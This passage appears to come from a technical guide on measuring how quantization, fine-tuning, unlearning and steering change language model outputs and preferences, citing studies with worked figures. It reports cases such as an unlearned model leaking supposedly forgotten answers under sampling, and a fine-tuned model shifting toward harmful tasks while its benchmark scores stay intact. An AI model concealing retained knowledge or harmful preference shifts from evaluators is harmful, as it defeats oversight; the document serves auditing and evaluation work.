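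Studies agree less on how accuracy changes as divergence rises. Helcig and colleagues describe accuracy as falling in a straight line at first and use that line to decide how far to compress a model, whereas Nikolić and colleagues found no such decline near the baseline. Both can be right if the decline is too small to detect there. One 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B had a divergence of 0.0172 nats and lost 2.06% of its original score, or about 1.2% for every 0.01 nats. At that rate, the scores of versions at 0.002 and 0.005 nats would differ by less than 0.4%, which would be hidden by the variation between runs.

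The slope also differs between models. The same compression method gave Llama-3.3-70B a larger divergence, 0.0244 nats, but it lost only 0.1% of its score. The line isn't reliable at heavier compression either. For a 3-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.051 nats, the rate from the 4-bit version predicts a loss of 6.1%, but the actual loss was 4.0%. In the ByteShape study, some Qwen versions kept 99% of their score with divergences as high as 0.094 nats, although that study used the full vocabulary and different text. So although one set of tests found no loss of accuracy below 0.01 nats, a divergence above that level doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen.

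A model's output can change even when divergence is low. Felicio's conversion implies that a divergence of 0.01 nats changes the top choice at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. The closer copy of Qwen3-8B had a divergence of 0.0023 nats, and its top choice differed from the original's at 1.9% of 6,531 positions. Rounding noise may account for some of these differences, since changing only the batch size altered 2.0% of the top choices in another model. Helcig and colleagues read the differences and found changes in wording and punctuation but no factual errors.

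A low average divergence can also hide a large change at a few important tokens. Random noise in the weights causes scattered damage, so tests that use it can't show that 0.01 nats is safe for a narrowly targeted intervention.

### The most that accuracy can change

Divergence limits how far a score can move, but the limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful as divergence grows. When a model samples its responses, the chance of a right answer can't change by more than the total variation between the two models' distributions over whole responses. By Pinsker's inequality, that total variation is at most √(KL/2). *TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, uses this inequality to prove a limit on how much a model can forget, though the limit it states is twice as loose.

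The KL here is for the whole response, which is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. With 0.05 nats per token, the limits are:

| Length of response | KL for the response | Largest possible change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.05 nats | 16 points |
| 10 tokens | 0.5 nats | 50 points |
| 40 tokens or more | 2 nats or more | 100 points |

A divergence of 0.05 nats per token sets no limit on how much accuracy can change when responses are of ordinary length. It does set a limit for short responses, but only on the prompts where the evaluator measured the divergence. A low divergence on Wikipedia articles, for example, doesn't limit how much the model's medical answers may have changed.

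### Divergence and forgetting after fine-tuning

The conversion to token flips, the missing correlation near the baseline and the 0.01-nat figure all come from three studies of compression or random noise, none of which tested ordinary fine-tuning, knowledge editing, unlearning or steering. Felicio's conversion relies on the logits shifting much as they would under random noise. Fine-tuning and steering push a model in a chosen direction, so the same divergence could come with many more or fewer flips than the conversion predicts. Anyone with access to both models can count the token flips directly, which takes no more computation than the divergence.

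Researchers studying fine-tuning have instead asked whether divergence predicts catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates responses from another source, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own responses. When models trained by the two methods had the same accuracy on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

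The KL divergence from the baseline, measured on the new task's prompts, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to errors in estimating KL and accuracy. If the relation is reliable, researchers can estimate forgetting from the divergence on their training data, which is useful because they can't test all of a model's earlier abilities.

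They also report an R² of 0.96, but for a small image-recognition network, not a language model. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on telling odd digits from even ones. The drop in its accuracy on clothing measured the forgetting. Any odd digit counted as a correct answer for an odd digit, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. KL divergence predicted forgetting better than total variation (R² of 0.80) or the size of the change in the weights (R² of 0.34 to 0.58).

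The best evidence that divergence is more than a by-product of the training method came from the same network. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which set of fully correct answers was closest to the network's original output. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They don't know why divergence on a new task damages old abilities, and they haven't tested whether the relation holds in the largest models.

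Later results from language models are mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning produced less divergence and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across its models, methods and datasets, divergence and forgetting had a correlation of only 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. Between two forms of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger divergence did not always cause more forgetting. In *GFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning again had the largest divergence and the most forgetting, but a comparison of only three training methods is weak evidence for a general rule.

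The relation between divergence and forgetting can even reverse from one dataset to another. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) taught new facts to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation was computed from only six fine-tuned models, so chance could explain the reversal.

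*CRAFT* (2026) found a correlation of −0.65 across 11 tasks, but the cause is specific to its method, which trains a model on a series of tasks and merges each update with earlier ones, giving less weight to updates that diverge more. The updates with the largest divergence therefore had the least effect on the final model. An evaluator using such a method needs to measure divergence after the merge.

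The choice of text may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that divergence measured on the old task's text limits forgetting. Divergence on the new task's text is informative only if the two kinds of text are similar enough. A model fine-tuned on chemistry questions could stay close to the baseline on chemistry but write code quite differently. To find out whether it can still program, the evaluator has to measure divergence on programming prompts.

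## Compare whole responses

Token-by-token measures compare models on the same fixed text, but users see the responses each model generates. Comparing whole responses shows how far small differences spread as a model writes, and whether the intervention has narrowed the range of answers it gives.

### How small differences grow

Each token flip changes the text that follows, so few long responses stay identical even when flips are rare. If each token has an independent 2% chance of flipping, a 200-token greedy response has a 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, chance of staying the same. The first flip comes at the 50th token on average.

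The 1.8% estimate is too low because token flips cluster. A flip rate of 2% means four flips per 200-token response on average, but flips happen at near ties, and some responses contain many more near ties than others. If half the responses had no flips and the other half had a flip rate of 4%, the average would still be 2%, but about 50% of the responses would be identical. Instead of estimating the number of identical responses, an evaluator can run the changed model over the baseline's greedy responses under teacher forcing and count those with no token flip, including at the end-of-text token.

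Different wording doesn't always mean different content. For example, the Feynman responses first differ where one has "Queens, New York" and the other has "New York City", and both are true. For maths problems, the evaluator can compare final answers and ignore the wording.

Responses with similar wording can also differ in content. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about invented authors. Two responses could give the same birthplace and date of birth but name different people, "Moshe Ben-David" and "Amos Golan". These responses are close when measured by shared words, although only one is right. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore used an entailment model, a program that checks whether one text implies another, and the response with the wrong name scored 0.

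### Divergence over a whole response

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the KL divergence of whole responses is also a sum:

KL(responses) = Σₜ E[KL(token *t*)]

This is the chain rule. E is the average over the texts that the baseline might have written before token *t*. The evaluator therefore has to sample responses from the baseline, score them with both models and add up the divergences. Divergences measured on Wikipedia articles or on the baseline's greedy responses give a different total because the preceding texts are different.

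Total variation has no such rule, because its values for single tokens don't determine its value for the whole response. Two examples with two-token responses show this, both with a total variation of 0.10 at each position. In the first, each token is a coin toss. The baseline's coin is fair and the changed model's coin lands heads 60% of the time, so the total variation between the whole responses is 0.11. In the second, 10% of the baseline's responses have a first token that the changed model never writes, and a different 10% have a second token that it never writes. The changed model can't produce any of these responses, which make up 20% of the baseline's, so the total variation is 0.20.

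Price and colleagues estimate total variation from whole responses instead:

1. Sample responses from the baseline.
2. Add up each response's token log probabilities under both models to get its total probability, *P* under the baseline and *Q* under the changed model.
3. Score the response 1 − *Q*/*P* if the changed model finds it less probable, and 0 otherwise.
4. Average the scores.

In the coin example, the baseline gives each of the four possible responses a probability of 0.25. The changed model gives them 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. The scores are 0, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.11, as before.

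Every score lies between 0 and 1, so the average settles quickly. By the formula that Price and colleagues give, 738 responses are enough to come within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence, however long the responses are. The total cost does depend on length, and on what the models reveal. Price and colleagues count one query each time the evaluator asks a model what comes after a given text. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their method needs this many queries for responses of *n* tokens and an error of ε:

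| What a query returns | Queries needed | Effect of doubling the length |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | *n*/ε² | Doubles the cost |
| Probabilities with random error σ | (*n* + *n*²σ²)/ε² | Between double and four times |
| One sampled token | *n*²*K*/ε² | Four times the cost |

*K* is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point. Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the first row by more than a constant factor. Whether the last row has to grow with the square of the length is still unknown. In their simulation with a known answer, reaching the same accuracy took about 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with exact probabilities. When they tried a simple version of the sampling method on real models, the estimate was still far too low after 250,000 samples per response. Rare tokens caused the underestimate, since measuring a token with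 a probability of one in a thousand takes over a thousand samples.

### Two programs running the same weights

Price and colleagues used their estimator to compare vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. Both ran the same Qwen3-0.6B weights. Each program generated 512 responses of 500 tokens to the same request for a story about a robot learning to paint, sampling from the 20 most probable tokens at each step. The total variation was 0.586, so an ideal guesser shown one response from a randomly chosen program would name the program correctly 79% of the time.

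This doesn't mean that either program writes worse stories. For tokens that both programs had in their top 20, the log probabilities typically differed by 0.051, which means the probabilities differed by about 5%. If these differences were independent, they would add up to about 0.051 × √500, or 1.1, over a 500-token response. The two programs' probabilities for the whole response would then typically differ by a factor of about three.

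About half of the 0.586 came from responses containing a token that one program had left out of its top 20. That program gives the whole response a probability of zero, which would make the KL divergence infinite. The total variation therefore depends heavily on the sampling settings. It was 0.86 when the programs sampled from only the top 5 tokens and 0.45 when they sampled from the top 100.

The value also depended on the prompt, ranging from 0.37 for a programming task to 0.59 for the story. The programs disagreed less where the model was confident, and the model was more confident when writing code. Price and colleagues compared only these two prompts in detail, and they call this explanation suggestive.

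Evaluators also need to score responses the same way the model generates them. In 37% of SGLang's own responses, its built-in function for scoring existing text gave a probability of zero to at least one token that SGLang had just generated. Price and colleagues avoided this by making each program generate the responses again, forcing it to pick the recorded token at every step. Changing only how they batched the responses for scoring also lowered the estimate, from 0.586 to 0.363 in batches of 256 and to 0.423 in batches of 1,024.

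Random noise makes the estimate too high. Price and colleagues reduce the noise by sending the same query repeatedly and averaging the probabilities. They tested this on different versions of attention, one of the main calculations in a language model. PyTorch's automatic setting was running a version called cuDNN. The two seemed to differ at first, but the estimate kept falling with more repeats, as it did when they compared cuDNN with itself. For two versions that did differ, the estimate levelled off above zero. Longer responses and noisier systems need more repeats, and repeats help only if their errors are close to independent.

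The noise in the comparison between vLLM and SGLang was tiny under the main settings, so repeating queries would not have removed the difference between them. An evaluator who ran the baseline in one and the changed model in the other would have counted a large software difference as an effect of the intervention.

### Testing models that return only text

Many hosted models return text without probabilities, but a two-sample test can still check whether two sets of responses are likely to have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing* for people who use a model through another company's service and want to know whether it matches the published weights.

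The test counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two baseline responses match at 12 positions on average, and two responses from the changed model match at 14. If a baseline response and a changed-model response match at only 10 on average, the models probably differ. The test statistic adds the two within-model averages and subtracts twice the between-model average, which here gives 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. To check whether 6 could be chance, the evaluator shuffles the responses between the two models many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give 6 or more. Statisticians call this kind of statistic a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

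Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model write 10 continuations of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 Wikipedia passages. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern added to the text) with a median power of 77.4%, where power is the share of repeated tests that detect a real difference. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

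The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps on 1,000 examples. It did so even when Gao and colleagues trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages, so the training had changed responses that had little to do with code. The test doesn't show how those responses changed.

"Model Equality Testing" reports that 11 of 31 commercial versions of Llama models tested in the summer of 2024 differed from the published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different model. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine companies tested and whose own models all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

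A larger distance again didn't necessarily mean a larger change in accuracy. On programming problems, the distance accounted for 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of models were far apart even though both failed almost every problem. In one such pair, one model wrote incorrect programs and the other wrote nonsense.

### What two-sample tests miss

Counting matches position by position ignores which tokens occur together in a response. Suppose the baseline writes "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half, while the changed model writes "yes, no" or "no, yes" equally often. At each position, both models write "yes" half the time, so the statistic averages zero even though the models never give the same response. An extra word at the start of a response can also produce a large distance without changing the meaning, because it shifts every later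 token by one position.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found the method less sensitive to light quantization, though they also used 25 Wikipedia passages and 50-token responses. On smaller models, the test's power to detect quantization was always below 20% and usually near 5%, the rate of false alarms. It worked better on 70-billion-parameter models, but lost power when only some of the responses came from the quantized copy. It isn't clear why the results for smaller models are so much worse than those of Gao and colleagues.

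Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model from its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 responses from each. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work by another group, similar classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time. So when a classifier can't tell two versions apart, the change may just be too small for it to detect.

A rank-based test can be more sensitive if the evaluator has the baseline's probabilities. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, for each prompt the evaluator takes one response from the hosted model and typically 100 from the baseline, then ranks them all by a score computed from the baseline's probabilities. If the models are the same, the hosted response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If it tends to fall near one end over many prompts, the models differ. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with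 a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared this test with the MMD test and one other on 4-bit and 8-bit copies of three models. None of the tests reliably detected the 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. The rank-based test did best in three of the other four cases.

### Measuring the range of responses

An intervention can leave a model's most likely answer alone and still make it give other answers less often. To measure this, the evaluator samples the same number of responses from each model with the same settings. Suppose 20 samples give these final answers to one question:

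| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Distinct answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.04 nats |
| Changed model | 18 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.39 nats |

Both models give the same number of distinct answers, but the changed model's entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is lower because that model concentrates on A. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy, which is 2.8 for the baseline and 1.5 for the changed model.

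For longer responses, evaluators can count the words and phrases that the samples share, though this again measures wording more than content. They should also compare the distribution of response lengths. Price and colleagues prevented the models from ending a response before 500 tokens, which made the comparison cleaner but would have hidden any shortening below that length caused by an intervention.

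Where answers are either right or wrong, pass@k measures how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability *p* of being right, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Pass@1 and pass@64 can rank two models in opposite orders, as in this constructed test of two questions:

| | Success rate on question 1 | Success rate on question 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
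|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98% |
| Changed model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Someone who takes the first answer would prefer the changed model, but someone who can check 64 answers, for example by running programs against tests, would prefer the baseline.

Putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average. The usual remedy is to draw *n* samples, with *n* at least *k*, count the number *c* that are right, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

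### Reinforcement learning and narrower answers

Reinforcement learning may produce this trade-off in real models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models from several families before and after training in which a program rewarded correct answers. All the reasoning paths in the trained models were already present in the originals. Training made successful paths more likely, but for some problems only the original model could produce a correct path.

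*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often raises pass@1 without raising pass@k at large *k*, and sometimes lowers it. Its explanation is that the model learns from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives it no successful example to learn from. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can enable a model to solve problems that the original could not. The narrowing may therefore result from the standard method and not from reinforcement learning in general.

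The two papers largely agree on how to interpret the results. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large *k* does not, training has mainly made existing solutions more likely. If the trained model solves problems that the original couldn't solve in the same number of attempts, it has gained something new. But a few new successes are weak evidence, because when Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model twice, it also appeared to gain some.

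Guessing also matters more as *k* grows. A model that guesses correctly 1% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Large values of *k* are therefore most informative when answers are hard to guess, or when the evaluator also checks the reasoning.

### What sampling reveals after unlearning

In unlearning, even a rare response can matter, because a single leaked password or private address may be enough to do harm. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten under greedy decoding, but some of its sampled responses contained the right answers.

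The upper confidence limit on the chance that a question would produce a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The limit also depends on the number of samples, so this doesn't mean that 38% of the responses leaked, or that those questions leaked more than 10% of the time. With no leaks in *n* samples, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). It takes 29 samples without a leak to bring the limit below 10%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

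An average score can also hide responses that reveal information the model was meant to unlearn. For two unlearning methods tested on questions about invented authors, the average score was the same under sampling as under greedy decoding, but individual responses varied considerably around that average, so some revealed more than the greedy answer did.

Reisizadeh and colleagues explain how one unlikely token can make the rest of an answer likely. In their example, greedy decoding never picks the "1" that begins a sensitive answer about a number of years. Once sampling picks it, the tokens that follow become much more likely. If the first token has a probability of 3% and the rest always follows, a single response leaks the answer 3% of the time, but a set of 128 responses includes at least one leak 98% of the time.

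They measured this with leak@k, which is calculated like pass@k but counts a revealed answer as a success. The table gives the share of questions about invented authors on which at least one response revealed the answer, at temperature 1:

| Version of Llama-3.2-1B | 1 response | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the authors | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the data to be forgotten | 16.9% | 62.2% |
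| NPO, which makes the unwanted answers less likely | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with an added penalty on varied answers | 24.6% | 76.4% |
| RULE, the method of Reisizadeh and colleagues | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model is an essential control because it had never seen the data but still "revealed" 62.2% of the answers in 128 attempts, presumably by guessing details such as an author's field. In another test, a model retrained without the news article was asked which number would replace bus route 666, and it gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples.

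Relative to this control, NPO removed about half of the excess leakage at 128 responses. Sampling therefore did reveal retained information, but much less than one would infer from the 74.5% alone. RULE's 4.1% is far below the control. That low rate suits someone who wants the answers never to appear, but it doesn't match a model that never saw the data, which would guess them more often.

Scholten and colleagues proposed the added penalty to reduce leaks by making responses to the forgotten questions less varied. It worked in their tests on Phi-1.5, another small model, but in the table NPO leaked slightly more with the penalty than without. The two groups used different models and scores, so this doesn't show that the penalty never works.

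Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of *p*. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that with *p* at 0.2, leakage on the author questions hardly rose as more responses were sampled, even at temperature 1. With *p* at 1, it rose even at temperature 0.2. An evaluation at low *p* is therefore weak evidence of how much a service would leak if its users can raise *p*.

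A model can also score zero for leakage because unlearning has damaged it. After NPO training on hazardous biology, another model produced gibberish, so its leakage score stayed at zero however many responses Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled.

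## Measure shifts in what the model prefers

An intervention can change which tasks a model chooses without changing its ability. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B, a large open model, on 1,485 examples, half of which were responses in the character of a sadist. The fine-tuned model's scores on MMLU and grade-school maths stayed within about one point of the original's. But given a choice between two tasks, it picked the harmful one 78% of the time. With a prompt that invoked the character, it ranked harmful requests among its favourite topics and mathematics last, roughly the reverse of the original's ranking.

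A model's preference here means how probable one option is relative to another. The term doesn't imply that the model wants or feels anything.

### Preference log-odds

The usual measure is the preference log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two options. It is zero when they are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. The shift is the changed model's log-odds minus the baseline's. If the model always picks one of the two, each of these changes is a shift of 0.85:

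| Baseline chooses A | Changed model chooses A | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 95.45% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 99.57% | 0.85 |

In every row, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 7/3. Adding 0.85 to A's logit would produce all three changes, so log-odds are a good way to compare an intervention's strength across questions. A user would notice the first change far more than the last, so a report should give the percentages too.

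When each option is a single token, the preference log-odds equals the logit difference, *z*(A) − *z*(B), because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. For longer options, the evaluator adds up the log probabilities of the tokens. Longer options usually have lower probabilities, which distorts the log-odds, but this distortion cancels in the shift if it is the same in both models.

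Many reports also give a "preference" measured by having a person or another model read one response from the original model and one from the changed model, then pick the better one. If the judge picks the changed model's response 60% of the time, that model's responses are probably better by the judge's standards, but this doesn't show what either model would choose. Fine-tuning could improve a model's poems and proofs without affecting which of the two it would rather write.

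### How to measure choices between pairs

1. Write pairs of options and show each pair in both orders, A first and then B first.
2. Repeat the question in several wordings, with different labels for the options.
3. Sample each version many times from both models with the same settings, or read the probabilities directly if they are available.
4. Record refusals and unreadable answers separately.
5. Fit a ranking model to each model's choices and compare the results.

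Both orders are necessary because models often favour a position. Suppose the preference for A adds *s* to the log-odds and being first adds *b*. The log-odds of choosing A are then *s* + *b* when A comes first and *s* − *b* when it comes second, so their average is *s*:

| | Chooses A when first | Chooses A when second | Preference *s* | Position effect *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
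| Changed model | 90% | 31% | 0.70 | 1.50 |

The intervention has made the model favour whichever option comes first. Someone who tested only the order with A first would wrongly conclude that the model's preference for A had increased.

Sampling error is large in small tests. With 100 samples from each model, a shift from 50% to 70% has a standard error of about 0.30 in log-odds, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 1.43. If a model never picks one of the options, its estimated log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count.

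The ranking model gives each option a score *u*. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

so the difference between two scores is the preference log-odds. The model also makes predictions that the evaluator can check. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C about 84% of the time. If it beats C only half the time, a single ranking doesn't describe the choices well.

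Only differences between scores have meaning, since adding 10 to all of them would leave the predicted choices the same. Gilg and colleagues therefore compared sets of scores by their correlation. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included real user requests, maths problems and harmful requests, and fitted scores with a similar model based on the normal curve. They then added the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and repeated the measurement on 200 tasks. The new scores had a correlation of 0.975 with the old ones, which gives a reference for how much scores vary when nothing important has changed. Under a prompt describing a cruel character, the correlation fell to −0.146.

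### A vector that moves choices

Gilg and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict each task's score. The probe's weights form the vector that moved Gemma's choices almost from one extreme to the other in the experiment with the random-vector control.

The vector also changed the model's choices when a prompt gave it a different character, such as a mathematician, a slacker or the cruel character. Steering moved the average share of choices for the favoured task from about 5% to 95% across six characters. The probe was trained only on the model's default choices, which the cruel character's scores tended to contradict, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.243 with those scores. The model therefore seems to represent preferences partly in the same way across these characters.

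A vector that predicts a model's choices can't necessarily change them. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted scores slightly better than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874, but steering moved the choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen steering test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, so it can't rule out a modest effect, though an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious.

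Gemma doesn't seem to need the vector to choose, either. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same, compared with 75% to 96% when they removed a random vector. Their simplest explanation is that the model computes the choice across many other directions. An evaluator who erases a preference vector should therefore measure the choices again before concluding that the preference is gone.

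Because preferences also depend on the prompt, an evaluator should repeat the test with the prompts that the finished application will use.

### Whether fitted preferences predict decisions

Researchers can fit preferences to almost any set of choices, so they need to check whether the fitted preferences describe what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this on four medical diagnosis problems in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave models a patient's details and asked, in separate prompts, for the probability of the disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They estimated the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

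If the model gives the disease a probability *p*, the expected costs are:

- Diagnose: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive
- Rule out: *p* × cost of a false negative
- Defer: cost of a deferral

The fitted model treats lower expected cost as higher probability, so the log-odds of one decision over another is the difference between their expected costs. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a missed case costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. At *p* = 0.3, the expected costs are 0.7 for diagnosing the disease, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. At *p* = 0.1, they are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, so ruling the disease out is best. An intervention that lowered the model's estimate from 0.3 to 0.1 would therefore change its decision without changing how it weighs the errors. For this reason, Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability as well as the decision.

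They compared the models' decisions with those implied by the fitted costs, and with those implied by the costs that the models reported when asked:

| Model | Decisions that match the fitted costs | Decisions that match the reported costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% |

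Asking a model what it prefers is a poor substitute for observing its choices. However, the fitted costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues estimated them from the same decisions used to test them. In some settings, the models also deferred almost every time. Any set of costs with a low enough value for deferral will match such decisions, so a close match may be weak evidence of how the model weighs false positives against false negatives.

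A harder test is whether the fitted costs can predict the effect of an intervention. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted how much this would improve their decisions. The predicted improvements correlated with the actual ones at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used costs fitted to the decisions made after the new instructions. This suggests that most of the error came from models adopting the requested costs imperfectly, although the 0.91 isn't a forecast because it relies on the outcome.

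The forecast failed when they gave the models accurate probabilities instead. Predicted and actual improvements then had a correlation of −0.26. Including a probability in the prompt made the models behave as if deferral had become more costly, so information meant to correct their beliefs also changed their preferences. An evaluator should therefore refit the costs after an intervention, even one meant to change only the model's beliefs.

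### When both options become unlikely

Preference log-odds depend only on the ratio between two probabilities, so they stay the same if both fall by the same factor. In this constructed example, a strong intervention produces the same shift as a mild one:

| | A | B | Anything else | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 | 2.20 |
| Mild steering | 63% | 27% | 10% | 0.85 | 2.20 |
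| Strong steering | 0.7% | 0.3% | 99% | 0.85 | −4.60 |

The strongly steered model hardly ever gives either answer, and it may be writing nonsense. The last column reveals the damage. It comes from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, who split the probability of each answer to a question *q* into two factors:

P(A | *q*) = P(*u* | *q*) × P(prefer A | *q*)

P(B | *q*) = P(*u* | *q*) × P(prefer B | *q*)

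Here *u* stands for utility, meaning that the model produces a coherent response that does what the prompt asks. The two preference probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(*u* | *q*) and leaves the preference log-odds. Adding them gives P(*u* | *q*) = P(A | *q*) + P(B | *q*), and so

utility log-odds = ln[(P(A) + P(B)) / (1 − P(A) − P(B))]

Xu and colleagues assume that preference and utility are independent for a given question. The equations fit any two probabilities, because any two can be written as a total and each one's share of it. But the assumption affects how to interpret the results. If an intervention makes one answer harder for the model to write, perhaps because that answer contains a rare word, the result will look like a change of preference.

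The formula also counts every response except A and B as a failure. That is reasonable for a question with two possible answers, but there are countless good restaurant reviews, each with a tiny probability. An intervention that changes only the wording could lower the measured utility. For open-ended tasks, the evaluator should read some responses before treating a fall in utility as damage.

Xu and colleagues measured both quantities in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B as they increased the strength of steering and two kinds of fine-tuning. Preference log-odds at first rose in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong interventions push the activations outside the range that the rest of the model can process reliably. An evaluator can plot both curves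 to find a strength that shifts the preference without lowering utility much.

### Checking for answers that are neither option

Another check is to let the model answer freely and count the responses that match neither option. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) did this in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* with models that read both text and images. They gave the models false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and asked about the same subject. They measured the log probability of the answer the model had learned in training minus that of the false answer.

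They then disabled the parts of the model thought to recall facts, five layers at a time. A fall in the measure could mean that the model had moved towards the false answer or that it was now giving some other answer. To distinguish these, they had a second model sort the free responses into the learned answer, the false answer and neither.

The share of "neither" answers stayed fairly low. It rose for one model, Ministral, so Paraselli and colleagues removed those responses and found the same trend in the rest. In a related experiment, they blocked the model from using the false statement while it processed the name or image of the subject, and "neither" answers stayed below 10%. These checks make it much more likely that the models really shifted between the two answers.

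### Choosing a measure for activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a model affect its answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes. Gilg and colleagues used pairs of prompts that offered Gemma the same two tasks in opposite orders, and copied the activations at the marker that ends the user's message. Copying every layer flipped the choice in 56.9% of cases. Copying a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half the choices between layers 28 and 34, and stopped working at layer 35.

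They also replaced both tasks in the second prompt with unrelated ones, and the flip rate fell from about 84% to 31%. The copied activations therefore carried some information about position, such as "choose the second task", along with information about the tasks themselves.

Flips are easy to interpret, but they miss any change too small to reverse the choice. The alternatives have different blind spots:

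| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one answer | Whether the answer is still likely | Effects on answers that are already very likely or very unlikely |
| Logit difference | The balance between two answers | A shift towards some third answer |
| KL divergence | Changes across the whole vocabulary | Which answer the change favoured |

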